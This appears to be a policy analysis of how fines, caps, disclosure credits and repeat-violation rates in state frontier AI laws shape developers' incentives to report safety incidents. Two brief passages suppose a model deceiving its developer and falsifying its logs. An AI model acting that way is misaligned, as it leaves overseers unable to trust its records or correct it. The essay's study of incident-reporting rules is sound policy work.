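Suppose a company failed to run a promised check on each of its three models, and a court would count three violations for those failures and one more for staying silent. Each violation carries a $1 million fine, with no reduction for reporting, and the probability of detection is 50 per cent. With no other costs, reporting costs $3 million and silence costs an average of $2 million, so the company saves money by staying silent. Now suppose reporting also involves $2 million in legal bills, and being caught after staying silent would cost the company $10 million in lost business. Reporting then costs $5 million and silence costs an average of $7 million, so reporting saves it money.

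### Without other costs, the size of the fine doesn't matter

If R and S are both zero, f appears in every term of the inequality and cancels out. For a company with at least one underlying violation, reporting is then cheaper when

a < p·(1 + k/m)

If a company with ten underlying violations gets no reduction for reporting, and silence counts as one more violation, it pays ten fines if it reports and eleven if it stays silent and is found out. Reporting is then cheaper only if p, the probability of being found out, is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If a court instead counted 60 violations for silence, perhaps one for each day, the company would risk 70 fines, and reporting would be cheaper whenever p was above 10/70, or about 0.14. Neither threshold changes with the size of the fine per violation, whether it is $1,000 or $10 million.

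The first case is more likely under the state acts. The table shows how high p must be for reporting to cost less than silence, assuming no other costs and no reduction for reporting. The middle column uses the wider reading of "subsequent violation", which applies the $3 million rate from the second violation on.

| Underlying violations | California, one violation for silence | New York or Illinois, one violation for silence | 60 violations for silence, all fined equally |
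|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 36 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The higher rate in New York and Illinois makes a big difference to a company with one underlying violation, because silence would add $3 million to a $1 million penalty. The effect is small for a company with ten, because most of the violations its report would reveal also carry the higher rate.

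The size of the fine cancels out only if each underlying violation and the silence carry the same fine. Because the amount depends on severity, a judge could impose $100,000 for each of ten missed checks and the full $1 million for hiding the incident. The company would then pay $1 million if it reported, and $2 million if it stayed silent and was found out. Reporting would be cheaper whenever p, the chance of discovery, was above 0.5, compared with 0.91 if all the fines were equal. How a judge ranks the violations by severity can therefore matter more than the maximum fine.

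Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, found that this difference between fines can be large enough to reverse the usual advice to raise fines. They were trying to explain why so many companies obey pollution limits even though the expected penalties are low. In their model, as Heyes describes it, a company's pollution-control machine can become unplugged, by accident or on purpose, and a company that reports this must also plug it back in. If the fine for the unplugged machine is too high, companies hide the problem and more machines stay unplugged. Under conditions Livernois and McKenna consider plausible, lower fines for breaking the limit lead more companies to obey it, and the cheapest way to reach a given level of pollution is to set that fine at zero.

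Their result depends on the fine for silence remaining in place. If there were no other costs, cutting every fine by the same proportion would not change whether reporting or silence is cheaper.

A heavy penalty for silence also gives a company more reason to avoid violations before any incident. A company with ten underlying violations, a $1 million fine for each and a 50 per cent chance of detection would expect to pay $5 million if it had no duty to report. If silence adds 60 violations, staying silent would cost an average of $35 million, so the company reports and pays the full $10 million, twice what it would expect to pay without the duty. If silence adds only one violation, the company stays silent and expects to pay $5.5 million.

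Kaplow and Shavell's result also gives the size of the reduction the company should get for reporting. When silence counts as one violation, the company will report if it pays slightly less than 55 per cent of the fines, and its underlying violations still cost it about $5.5 million. A larger reduction would also persuade it to report, but would make the underlying violations cheaper than before.

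### With no underlying violations, fines can only encourage reporting

If a report would reveal no underlying violations, m is zero and the inequality becomes

R < p·(k·f + S)

The company now faces the fine only if it stays silent, so raising the fine, or counting more violations, can only make reporting more attractive. This applies to a company that kept all its promises. It also applies to one whose underlying violations officials have already discovered, because it will pay for those whether or not it reports.

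The fine may still be too small to change the decision. Suppose reporting would cost a company $2 million in lawyers' fees and delays, silence has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, and detection would cost the company nothing besides the fine. If silence counts as one violation, the fine would have to exceed $4 million to make reporting cheaper, but none of the three states could impose more than $1 million for a first violation.

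### A cap can remove the extra penalty for silence

Now suppose that the law caps the total fine at C, and that the underlying violations alone would reach the cap. If the reduction applies to the capped total, a company that reports pays a·C + R, while a company that stays silent pays p·(C + S) on average. The number of violations counted for silence no longer affects the comparison, because the company would already owe the maximum. If reporting earns no reduction and there are no other costs, the company pays C if it reports and p·C on average if it doesn't, so silence is cheaper unless detection is certain.

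Economists call this a loss of marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that a further offence brings. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, use the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives the kidnapper no further reason not to kill. They also point out that keeping penalties for lesser offences low, to leave room for higher ones, may lead more people to commit the lesser offences.

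The higher the cap, the less it discourages reporting. A company facing penalties of $1 million each for ten underlying violations and 60 more for staying silent would report if p was above 0.14 with no cap, or above 0.25 with a $40 million cap. With a cap of $10 million or less, it would never save money by reporting.

A cap can also cancel a reduction for reporting if a court applies the reduction first. Suppose the cap is $5 million and the company gets half off each of its ten $1 million fines. The total falls from $10 million to $5 million, but the cap would have reduced it to $5 million anyway. The reduction helps the company here only if the court applies it to the capped amount, which would bring the total to $2.5 million.

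The frontier AI acts do not cap total fines, but Heyes notes that a company's wealth limits what it can pay. If a company's underlying violations would already bankrupt it, a further fine for not reporting will not deter it, and silence gives it a chance of survival. This is unlikely to affect the largest developers, but it could matter to one near the $500 million revenue threshold if a court counted violations by the day.

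### When a larger fine encourages reporting

When there are other costs, the fine no longer cancels out. Subtracting the cost of reporting from the cost of silence gives the amount that a company saves by reporting:

f·[p·(m + k) − a·m] + p·S − R

Only the first term contains the fine, so raising the fine makes reporting more attractive if the expression in square brackets is positive and silence more attractive if it is negative. The expression is positive when a·m < p·(m + k). For a company with underlying violations, this is the same as a < p·(1 + k/m), the condition for reporting when there were no other costs.

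Consider a company with ten underlying violations, a detection probability of 50 per cent and no reduction for reporting. If silence counts as one additional violation, the expression in brackets is −4.5, so every extra $1 million on the fine per violation adds $4.5 million to the advantage of silence. Suppose the other costs favour reporting by $10 million, because exposure would badly damage the company's reputation. With a $1 million fine, the company saves $5.5 million by reporting. With a $10 million fine, it saves $35 million by staying silent. Silence becomes cheaper than reporting when the fine passes about $2.2 million.

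If silence counts as 60 violations, the expression is 25, and raising the fine makes reporting more attractive instead. Suppose the other costs favour silence by $30 million. With a $1 million fine, the company saves $5 million by staying silent, but with a $10 million fine it saves $220 million by reporting.

If a court would count silence as one violation, California's cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million probably made reporting more attractive to a company with several underlying violations, unless the company thought detection was very likely. But the cut reduced the incentive to report for a company with no underlying violations, which could be fined only for staying silent.

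### What the calculation assumes

The inequality assumes that the company is risk neutral, meaning that it treats an uncertain cost as equal to its average. Many companies are risk averse and would pay more than the average to avoid a gamble. If silence carries a 25 per cent chance of losing $40 million, its average cost is $10 million. A risk-neutral company would not pay $11 million to report, but a risk-averse one might. Kaplow and Shavell show that confession is even more useful when people dislike risk, because it replaces a gamble with a known payment.

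For a risk-averse company, the size of the fine matters even without other costs. The amount it would pay beyond the average loss to avoid a gamble grows roughly with the square of the sum at stake, as long as that sum is small relative to the company's wealth. Tripling the fine triples the cost of reporting and the average cost of silence, but it makes this extra amount about nine times larger. Larger fines would therefore push the company towards reporting, provided it knew what reporting would cost.

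A frontier developer can't be sure how a court would count violations. Suppose its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance that a court would count each day as a separate violation. The company faces that 5 per cent chance if it reports, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if it stays silent and the probability of detection is 10 per cent. A risk-averse developer could then be more reluctant to report than a risk-neutral one. Managers who like risk would respond differently. Becker showed that such people respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the rise in the punishment.

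The inequality also takes p as known, when a company can only estimate it. If the company is risk neutral, this uncertainty makes no difference as long as its estimate is right on average. An even chance that p is 0.1 or 0.9 has the same effect as a p of 0.5. But a company that overestimates p would be more willing to report, and Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites survey evidence that businesses producing small amounts of hazardous waste greatly overestimate the chance of an inspection. Other companies may correctly believe that nobody will ever find out. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some people stay silent, so regulators may mostly receive reports of incidents that were likely to come to light anyway.

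The number of people who know about an incident gives a rough idea of p. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities, p is about 0.64 when 20 people know and 0.92 when 50 do. If silence counts as one violation and there are no other costs, 20 people would be enough to make a Californian company report an incident with one underlying violation, and 50 would be just enough for an incident with ten.

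A company can also change p by restricting what staff write down or by not looking for violations. In Heyes's model of pollution control, companies spend money to make their plants harder to inspect. More frequent inspections or stiffer penalties can then leave the environment worse off, because companies put more effort into hiding. In the inequality, p would fall as f rises, so a larger fine may fail to encourage reporting even when the condition for it to do so holds at the current p.

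Finally, the inequality treats the company as a single decision-maker. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Han, 2015) separates the employee who commits the harmful act from the employer, who can write a contract that prevents or tolerates it, and examines what each should pay after a confession. Under the state AI acts, the main penalties fall on the company. An engineer who skipped a safety check may expect to lose their job if the incident comes out, regardless of how many violations a court would count against the company. The engineer may therefore hide an incident that the company would have wanted to report.

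Cohen points out that individuals, rather than firms, take the actions that cause pollution, and Heyes adds that fining shareholders works only if they can influence what employees do. A company can influence its employees by applying Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning to them, treating an employee who admits a mistake more leniently than one whose mistake is discovered another way.

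## The view that mounting penalties discourage reporting

Critics of mounting penalties argue that the penalties influence a company even before it knows about an incident, when it is deciding how hard to look for one. In their view, a report leads officials to every related breach, the fines grow with each one, and the company's lawyers cannot put a limit on the total. The company therefore has reasons to monitor less, to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly and to put little in writing.

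Legal scholars have made most of this case. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) set out the theory for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compared ways of correcting the problem. The best evidence from practice comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which reports interviews with people who deal with the aftermath of cyberattacks.

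Trade groups have mostly attacked the penalties in AI bills for reasons other than their effect on reporting. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the penalties "excessively harsh". It also objected that developers would have to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, with a certainty that might be impossible to obtain. A coalition letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024) made a similar complaint about penalties and warned that unclear rules would discourage innovation. When SB 53 followed with a maximum penalty of $1 million, CalChamber and two technology associations concentrated on which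 developers it covered, trade secrets and whistleblowers, judging by the letter that State Assembly committee staff quoted.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include insurers and researchers at AI companies, comes closer to the scholars' argument. It recommends that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents, clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, so that institutions can learn from failures.

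### What a report exposes

Officials can learn where to look from even a short incident report. Arlen and Kraakman pointed out that the government can subpoena a company's records, and that American companies cannot refuse by claiming self-incrimination. They cited the trading firm Princeton Newport, where investigators found evidence in the firm's documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls. A frontier developer's logs could likewise show which promised safety checks its staff had skipped.

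The company's lawyers must then advise on a total that could be $2 million or $310 million, depending on how a court counts. In New York and Illinois they will have 72 hours, and nobody may know by then what went wrong. Early explanations are often mistaken. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who blamed a breach on the IT director's compromised computer, until timestamps showed that the attack had started earlier.

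This part of the argument doesn't apply to every incident. A model can deceive its developer even when staff have run every check in the company's framework. For a company with no underlying violations, a larger penalty can only encourage reporting. California also lets developers amend their reports as they learn more, which makes an honest early mistake less risky.

But a company may not know within three days whether it has any underlying violations. Suppose its framework contains 40 promises, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being broken at any given time. The chance that at least one is broken is about 55 per cent. An incident would probably lead to scrutiny of only some of the promises, but a cautious lawyer could not rule out a violation. A company therefore has most reason to fear a long list of fines if it has made many detailed promises and doesn't keep good track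 of them.

### Why a company might look less

Arlen's theory concerns policing measures, which is Arlen and Kraakman's term for steps that make the authorities more likely to catch a wrongdoer, including monitoring, internal investigations and reporting. Employees who expect to be caught commit fewer offences, which reduces the company's fines. Arlen and Kraakman call this the deterrent effect. But policing also makes the company more likely to pay for the offences that still happen, which they call the liability enhancement effect.

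They give the example of a company where, without monitoring, five employees commit an offence and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence. The company pays one fine on average. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company pays 1.5 fines on average, plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore saves money by not monitoring, however large the fine is.

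The same thing could happen to a frontier developer. Suppose that without automated monitoring it would violate its framework ten times a year, and the state would detect each breach with a probability of 0.1. Monitoring would let engineers correct some faults early, cutting breaches to eight a year. But it would also create records and make more employees aware of the remaining breaches, raising the probability of detection to 0.3.

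| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 8 |
| Probability of detecting each | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average number of fines | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Average cost at $1 million per violation | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| Average cost at $10 million per violation | $10 million | $24 million |

Monitoring makes the company safer but more than doubles its expected fines. For monitoring to lower those fines, it would have to cut violations from ten to three or fewer. A larger fine raises the extra cost of monitoring from $1.4 million to $14 million.

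The table leaves out a company's other reasons to monitor. If each breach also cost the company $1 million in lost work and repairs, avoiding two breaches would save $2 million, which would outweigh the extra fines at the $1 million rate but not at the $10 million rate. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to know what their models are doing, so the current maximum penalties probably have only a modest effect on monitoring, unless a court might count violations in large numbers.

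The result also depends on how many offences monitoring prevents. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the probability of detection from one in five to one in three. The average number of fines falls from one to two-thirds, so a larger fine gives the company more reason to monitor. A system that stops a model during a forbidden action might have this effect. Reviewing logs weeks later is closer to the first example, since it is better at finding breaches than at preventing them.

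### Reporting clocks that start on discovery

California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. A company that never discovers an incident cannot miss the deadline, so the reporting duty gives it a reason not to look. Monitoring also has greater downsides for an honest company than for a dishonest one, because the honest one will report what it finds.

Organisations sometimes avoid learning about their own problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which described "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures. The example shows that an industry can follow its procedures and still miss serious dangers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fines, because Kierans and colleagues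 do not attribute the overlooking to penalties for each violation.

Legislators could instead start the clock when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident. None of the three states has done this, though New York and Illinois come closer than California with their "reasonable belief" standard. A developer there cannot ignore evidence it already has, but it can still avoid collecting evidence. An attorney general might argue that deliberately avoiding a fact amounts to knowing it, which American courts accept in many criminal cases. That argument would require evidence that the avoidance was deliberate.

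Penalties that depend on knowledge can also reward a company for not looking for violations. In July 2025, according to the California State Assembly, a committee proposed a maximum of $1 million for a first violation that was knowing and created a serious risk, but only $100,000 if the company had not known. A company could therefore have cut its maximum fine by 90 per cent by avoiding learning about a dangerous violation. The final act removes that advantage by setting a single maximum of $1 million. It also drops a useful provision that would have given a company 30 days to correct a first unknowing, low-risk violation without paying a penalty.

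### A duty to monitor

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make the fine depend on whether the company met duties such as monitoring its employees. Suppose a company's expected fines are $2 million, monitoring costs $1 million, and a company that monitors properly pays no fine. The company will monitor, because doing so halves its costs. Such duties also make employees believe the company will investigate them, since they know it would pay more if it didn't.

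Arlen and Kraakman would still penalize diligent companies, because a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes will do too much of the harmful activity. They prefer what they call a composite regime, with high penalties for companies that fail in their duties and smaller but still substantial ones for companies that fulfil them. This requires courts to know what good monitoring looks like, which is difficult for a new technology. They argue that even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring, whereas liability without a duty may produce none.

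The state AI acts contain half of this solution. A large developer commits a violation if it promises in its framework to monitor its models and then doesn't. But a company that monitors as promised gets no guaranteed reduction in its other fines, and it decides how much monitoring to promise.

The penalty needed to make monitoring worthwhile depends on how likely officials or auditors are to notice when a company doesn't monitor. In the table's example, the company expects to pay 1.4 more fines if it monitors. If officials had a 0.1 probability of noticing the omission, a court would have to count it as 14 violations to make up the difference. If an auditor had a 0.9 probability of noticing, two violations would be more than enough. Illinois will require annual audits of compliance with frameworks from 2028. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before they passed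 it, so the incentive not to monitor will be harder to remove there.

### Narrow classifications

Someone at the company has to decide whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers who find that a model has falsified its logs might honestly disagree about whether this meets that standard, and lawyers who expect a report to expose several violations have a reason to side with the engineers who think it doesn't.

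The acts' good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not failures to report, so a developer that wrongly decides an event is not an incident, and so does not report it, has still broken the law. Whether this deters misclassification depends again on the chance of detection. This part of the argument is plausible but hard to test, because the states' annual totals of reported incidents do not include events that companies decided not to call incidents.

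### What lawyers did after cyberattacks

There is much better evidence that companies write less down. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others involved in responding to cyberattacks. Lawyers often direct the whole response, partly so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege, which lets it keep its communications with them confidential. Two court rulings, in 2020 and 2021, made lawyers doubt that privilege would cover an investigator's report on what went wrong.

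None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75 per cent of cases before the first of these rulings and in at most 25 per cent afterwards. A forensic investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than one time in twenty, because it would have to list all the "screw ups".

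When lawyers did allow a report, they controlled the wording. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable. Several lawyers also kept security recommendations out of reports, in case the company ignored one that would have prevented a later attack.

Investigators said that technical advice was hard to pass on orally, that staff who heard it might leave, and that IT departments struggled to get money for repairs without a written recommendation. Lawyers also often refused to give regulators written material. They were more willing to document attacks on companies with good security, so there were fewer written accounts of the worst failures.

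The interviews support the critics' claim that fear of liability can reduce what a company records. They do not show how common each practice is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not include companies' in-house lawyers. The lawyers interviewed worried mostly that customers would sue and use a report to prove negligence. A fine for each violation might produce a similar fear, but the study did not measure that.

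However, several lawyers said they might ask for a final report if a client faced close regulatory scrutiny, to show that it had responded properly. Most interviewees also thought the risk of creating damaging documents did not really stop companies from testing their security before an attack, because the benefits were so much greater. Some lawyers disagreed, and several toned down alarming assessments. The study is therefore good evidence that companies write less down, but much weaker evidence that they stop looking for security problems.

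Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's exposure and make insurance easier to get. This is compatible with the cybersecurity interviews, because records help a company that took proper care and harm one that did not, and the lawyers in those interviews acted accordingly.

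A frontier developer could follow the same advice and still report on time. It would send the state a short description of the incident and ask its investigators to explain the cause only in a meeting. Officials would know about the incident, but neither they nor the developer's future employees would have a written account of its cause. Schwarcz and colleagues recommend protecting the confidentiality of incident investigations whether or not a lawyer directs them, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence.

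### When the company has nothing left to lose

Critics of mounting penalties also rely on marginal deterrence, an idea the economist George Stigler set out in 1970. They argue that once the penalties for a company's underlying violations could ruin it, a further fine for hiding them adds no deterrence.

If a New York court counted each model on each day as a separate violation and applied the higher rate to every violation after the first, the invented developer that missed a security check on three models for 90 days would face a maximum penalty of $808 million for the missing checks. If the developer could pay no more than $200 million, a penalty that large would bankrupt it whether or not it had reported the incident.

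But a court would probably count far fewer violations. If it treated the missing check as one violation, the maximum penalty for that would be $1 million, and a failure to report could add as much as $3 million. Hiding the incident would then expose the developer to a much larger penalty than the one it already faced. A company with $20 billion in revenue would probably survive even the $808 million penalty, so concealment would still increase what it had to pay.

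## The view that large penalties are what make reporting worthwhile

Supporters of large penalties argue that most companies will keep quiet about incidents unless hiding them is expensive. Reporting an incident takes management time, adds legal fees, may delay a product, and attracts officials' attention. Without a penalty, hiding it has no consequences for the company until someone reveals it. Because a company can hide an incident for months, supporters also argue that the penalty must be able to grow over that time.

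Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that "if there's no financial penalty, then there's absolutely no reason to comply." She described tech companies as so "transactional" that even a low fine sends them a message. But a company that treats a fine as a price will also compare it with what it would lose by reporting, so the fine may need to be much higher than California's to make reporting worthwhile.

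Competition strengthens the argument. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The letter is reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. A developer that reports an incident takes on burdens that a rival avoids by staying silent, and a penalty for silence reduces the rival's advantage.

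### What $1 million is worth to a frontier developer

The table compares the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation with the revenue of companies of different sizes, using rounded 2025 figures for Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of it | Time taken to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the legal threshold) | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
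| $200 billion (Meta) | 0.0005% | 2.6 minutes |
| $400 billion (Alphabet) | 0.00025% | 1.3 minutes |

Meta and Alphabet earn most of this money from advertising, but the acts include affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is large, and the parent company can pay its subsidiary's fine.

Reporting can easily cost more than $1 million. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has no underlying violations, and expects a report to delay a product and cost it 1 per cent of one week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. If silence has a 50 per cent chance of detection and counts as one violation, the expected penalty is $500,000. A Californian court would have to count at least eight violations to make reporting cheaper than silence. In New York or Illinois, four would be enough under the wider reading of "subsequent violation".

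This is why supporters of large penalties oppose a cap. When the fine per violation is small, the total is large enough to matter only if there are many violations. In this example, a $5 million cap would keep the average cost of not reporting at $2.5 million or less, so the company would never save money by reporting.

Penalties from more states can also raise the total, but slowly. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* pointed out that a New York law copied from California's would mostly repeat duties large developers already had, and would mainly add a second attorney general able to punish them. If all three states fined the developer in the example $1 million for the same failure to report, its average cost would rise only to $1.5 million.

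### How the maximums came down

Legislators began with penalties that grew with the cost of a developer's models, then switched to fixed sums and reduced them.

| Bill | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% |
| New York, RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | 5% of total computing cost | 15% |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
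| California, SB 53 in committee, July 2025 | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, by seriousness | $10 million, for the most serious only |
| California, SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, governor's proposal, December 2025 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315, July 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |

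The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) applied the penalty percentages to everything a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. A developer that had spent $2 billion would have faced up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one. Developers would have reported this spending themselves, which would have given them a reason to understate it.

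The version the New York State Senate passed in June replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million and made the amount depend on severity. The fixed sums lowered the maximum for companies that had spent more than $200 million on computing and raised it for those that had spent less.

California's cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only repeat violations that were both knowing and dangerous. The July amendments, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have capped penalties at $10,000 for a violation that was unknowing and created no serious danger, $100,000 for one that was either knowing or dangerous, $1 million for one that was both, and $10 million for another violation of that last kind by the same company. The maximum for a first knowing and dangerous concealment therefore stayed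 at $1 million, while the maximum for an accidentally late report that endangered nobody rose a hundredfold.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to that increase, calling a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" excessive. They wanted the state to pursue only material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation without a penalty. They also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days.

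Supporters of the bill said less about why they settled on $1 million. At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called it "very light touch". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had made individual edits and why, they said they were unable to answer.

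Legislators were raising some penalties elsewhere. On the day California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval, the legislature also approved higher fines for companies that break the state's antitrust law, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Vote to Increase Fines Under Antitrust Law* (2025). The maximum criminal fine for a company rose from $1 million to $6 million per violation, and Crowell & Moring's *California Increases Antitrust Penalties* (2025) noted that the attorney general sponsored the bill.

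In New York, the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, disagreed with Governor Kathy Hochul over penalties. David Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Hochul's rewrite replaced both of the legislature's amounts with $1 million for any violation. Technology lobbyists had argued that states should pass uniform laws to give the industry certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That argument supports matching California's figure whatever its size, so it does not show that $1 million is enough to make companies report.

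The sponsors got the higher rate for later violations restored, but at $3 million instead of the original $30 million. Illinois then adopted New York's amounts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support is consistent with either side of the argument, since they may have wanted credible rules or may have found these penalties easy to accept.

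### The objection to forgiving companies that report

Critics of mounting penalties often propose a disclosure credit, a lower fine for a company that reports its own violation. Supporters of large penalties reply that companies will expect the credit and take less care to avoid violations.

Suppose a safety check costs $600,000 a year, and skipping it would certainly lead to an incident. The fine for skipping it is $1 million, and the state has a 70 per cent chance of finding out. Skipping the check would cost the company $700,000 on average, so it runs the check. If the state halves the fine for companies that report, the company can save $100,000 by skipping the check, reporting the incident and paying $500,000. The state then gets an honest report, but the incident would not have happened without the reduced fine.

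The objection is sound against a credit of this size, but much weaker against a smaller one. With a 30 per cent reduction, the company would pay $700,000 if it reported, the same as it would pay on average if it stayed silent, and it would still run the check. This follows Kaplow and Shavell's rule that those who confess should pay the expected penalty for staying silent. But legislators have to set the percentage in law before anyone knows the chance of detection, which varies from one incident to another.

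A right to correct violations without penalty can be more damaging than a credit. The July version of SB 53 treated a missing document as corrected if the company submitted it within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general, even after the original deadline. The bill limited this right to first, accidental, low-risk violations. Trade groups wanted a longer period, and their request did not include that limit. If such a right covered incident reports, a company could hide an incident, wait for the attorney general to find out, and then file the report without being fined for hiding it, however likely detection was.

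Credits might also encourage developers to report minor matters. California invites but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. If prosecutors rewarded a good record of reporting, a developer could easily build one from these voluntary reports and use it to reduce the fine for a serious violation. Officials would also have to read all the reports. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits this problem for required reports, and prosecutors could avoid most of the rest by giving credit only for the violations that a report reveals.

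### Higher fines for repeat offenders

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* listed the $3 million fine for repeat violations among the New York law's improvements on California's. The usual reasoning for raising the fine is that a first violation may be an honest mistake by a company still learning the rules, while a second suggests that the first fine was too small to change its behaviour. Higher fines for repeat violations let the state treat a first mistake leniently without letting a rich company pay the same small amount every year.

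But a company's record of violations depends partly on its honesty. If two developers break the same promises, the one that reports its incidents will have the longer record and pay the higher rate.

A New York developer with a clean record and one underlying violation pays $1 million if it reports and $4 million if it stays silent and the state finds out. If it considers only this incident, reporting is cheaper when the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. But if the company expects the state to fine it for an unrelated violation within a few years, a fine today could raise that later fine from $1 million to $3 million. Adding the extra $2 million brings the cost of reporting to $3 million and the cost of being caught to $6 million. Reporting is then cheaper only when the chance of detection is above 50 per cent, the same as in California, so the higher rate no longer gives this company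 any extra reason to report.

Filing a report is not itself a violation, so a developer that keeps its promises could report ten incidents and still have a clean record. The rule is hardest on a company that monitors closely, finds its own lapses and discloses them. Legislators could avoid this by leaving self-reported breaches out of the record, or by reserving the higher rate for companies that conceal incidents repeatedly. California's July draft came close to the second option, because accidental lapses would never have raised a company's maximum penalty to $10 million.

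### What critics reply

Critics of mounting penalties answer that courts rarely impose the maximum. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge set the penalty per violation at half the legal limit, and in the case of the steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum, the judge imposed less than a third of the possible total. These are only two cases and both penalties were still large, but a developer's lawyers would mention them when estimating a fine.

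A very large penalty also has little effect if managers think it improbable. Suppose a developer could hide an incident for 40 days, and its managers see a 2 per cent chance that a Californian court would count each day as a violation. If the court imposed the maximum of $1 million per violation, the average fine for a developer that was caught would be about $1.8 million. A fixed penalty of $5 million for concealment would deter the managers far more, even though it is an eighth of the $40 million that counting by the day could produce. Risk-averse managers would give the $40 million more weight than this average does, but probably not enough to close the gap. Supporters who want a credible threat therefore have good reason to prefer a clear, high penalty for concealment to an uncertain count.

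The critics' most serious reply is that large fines for the underlying violations discourage reporting, because a company that reports is certain to pay them, while one that stays silent may never do so. Counting violations without limit strengthens the incentive to report only if the additional violations arise from the failure to report.

### Whether the fines fall on the breach or on the silence

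Both sides can accept that last point, and it locates their real disagreement. Suppose the fines for the underlying violations total B, the fine for concealment is C, and the chance of detection is p. With no credit for reporting and no other costs, a company that reports pays B, and one that stays silent pays p·(B + C) on average. Reporting is cheaper when

C > B·(1 − p)/p

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine for concealment, as a multiple of the fines for the breaches |
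|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |

Supporters of large penalties are right that raising C encourages reporting, however high it goes, but critics are right that raising B discourages it. Their disagreement over whether penalties should mount is therefore mostly about which of the two will grow when a court counts violations.

Under the current acts, a court would probably count a late or missing report as one violation, while the promises a developer has broken in its framework could easily number ten. The open-ended counting that supporters of large penalties rely on would then mainly increase the penalties a developer risks by reporting truthfully.

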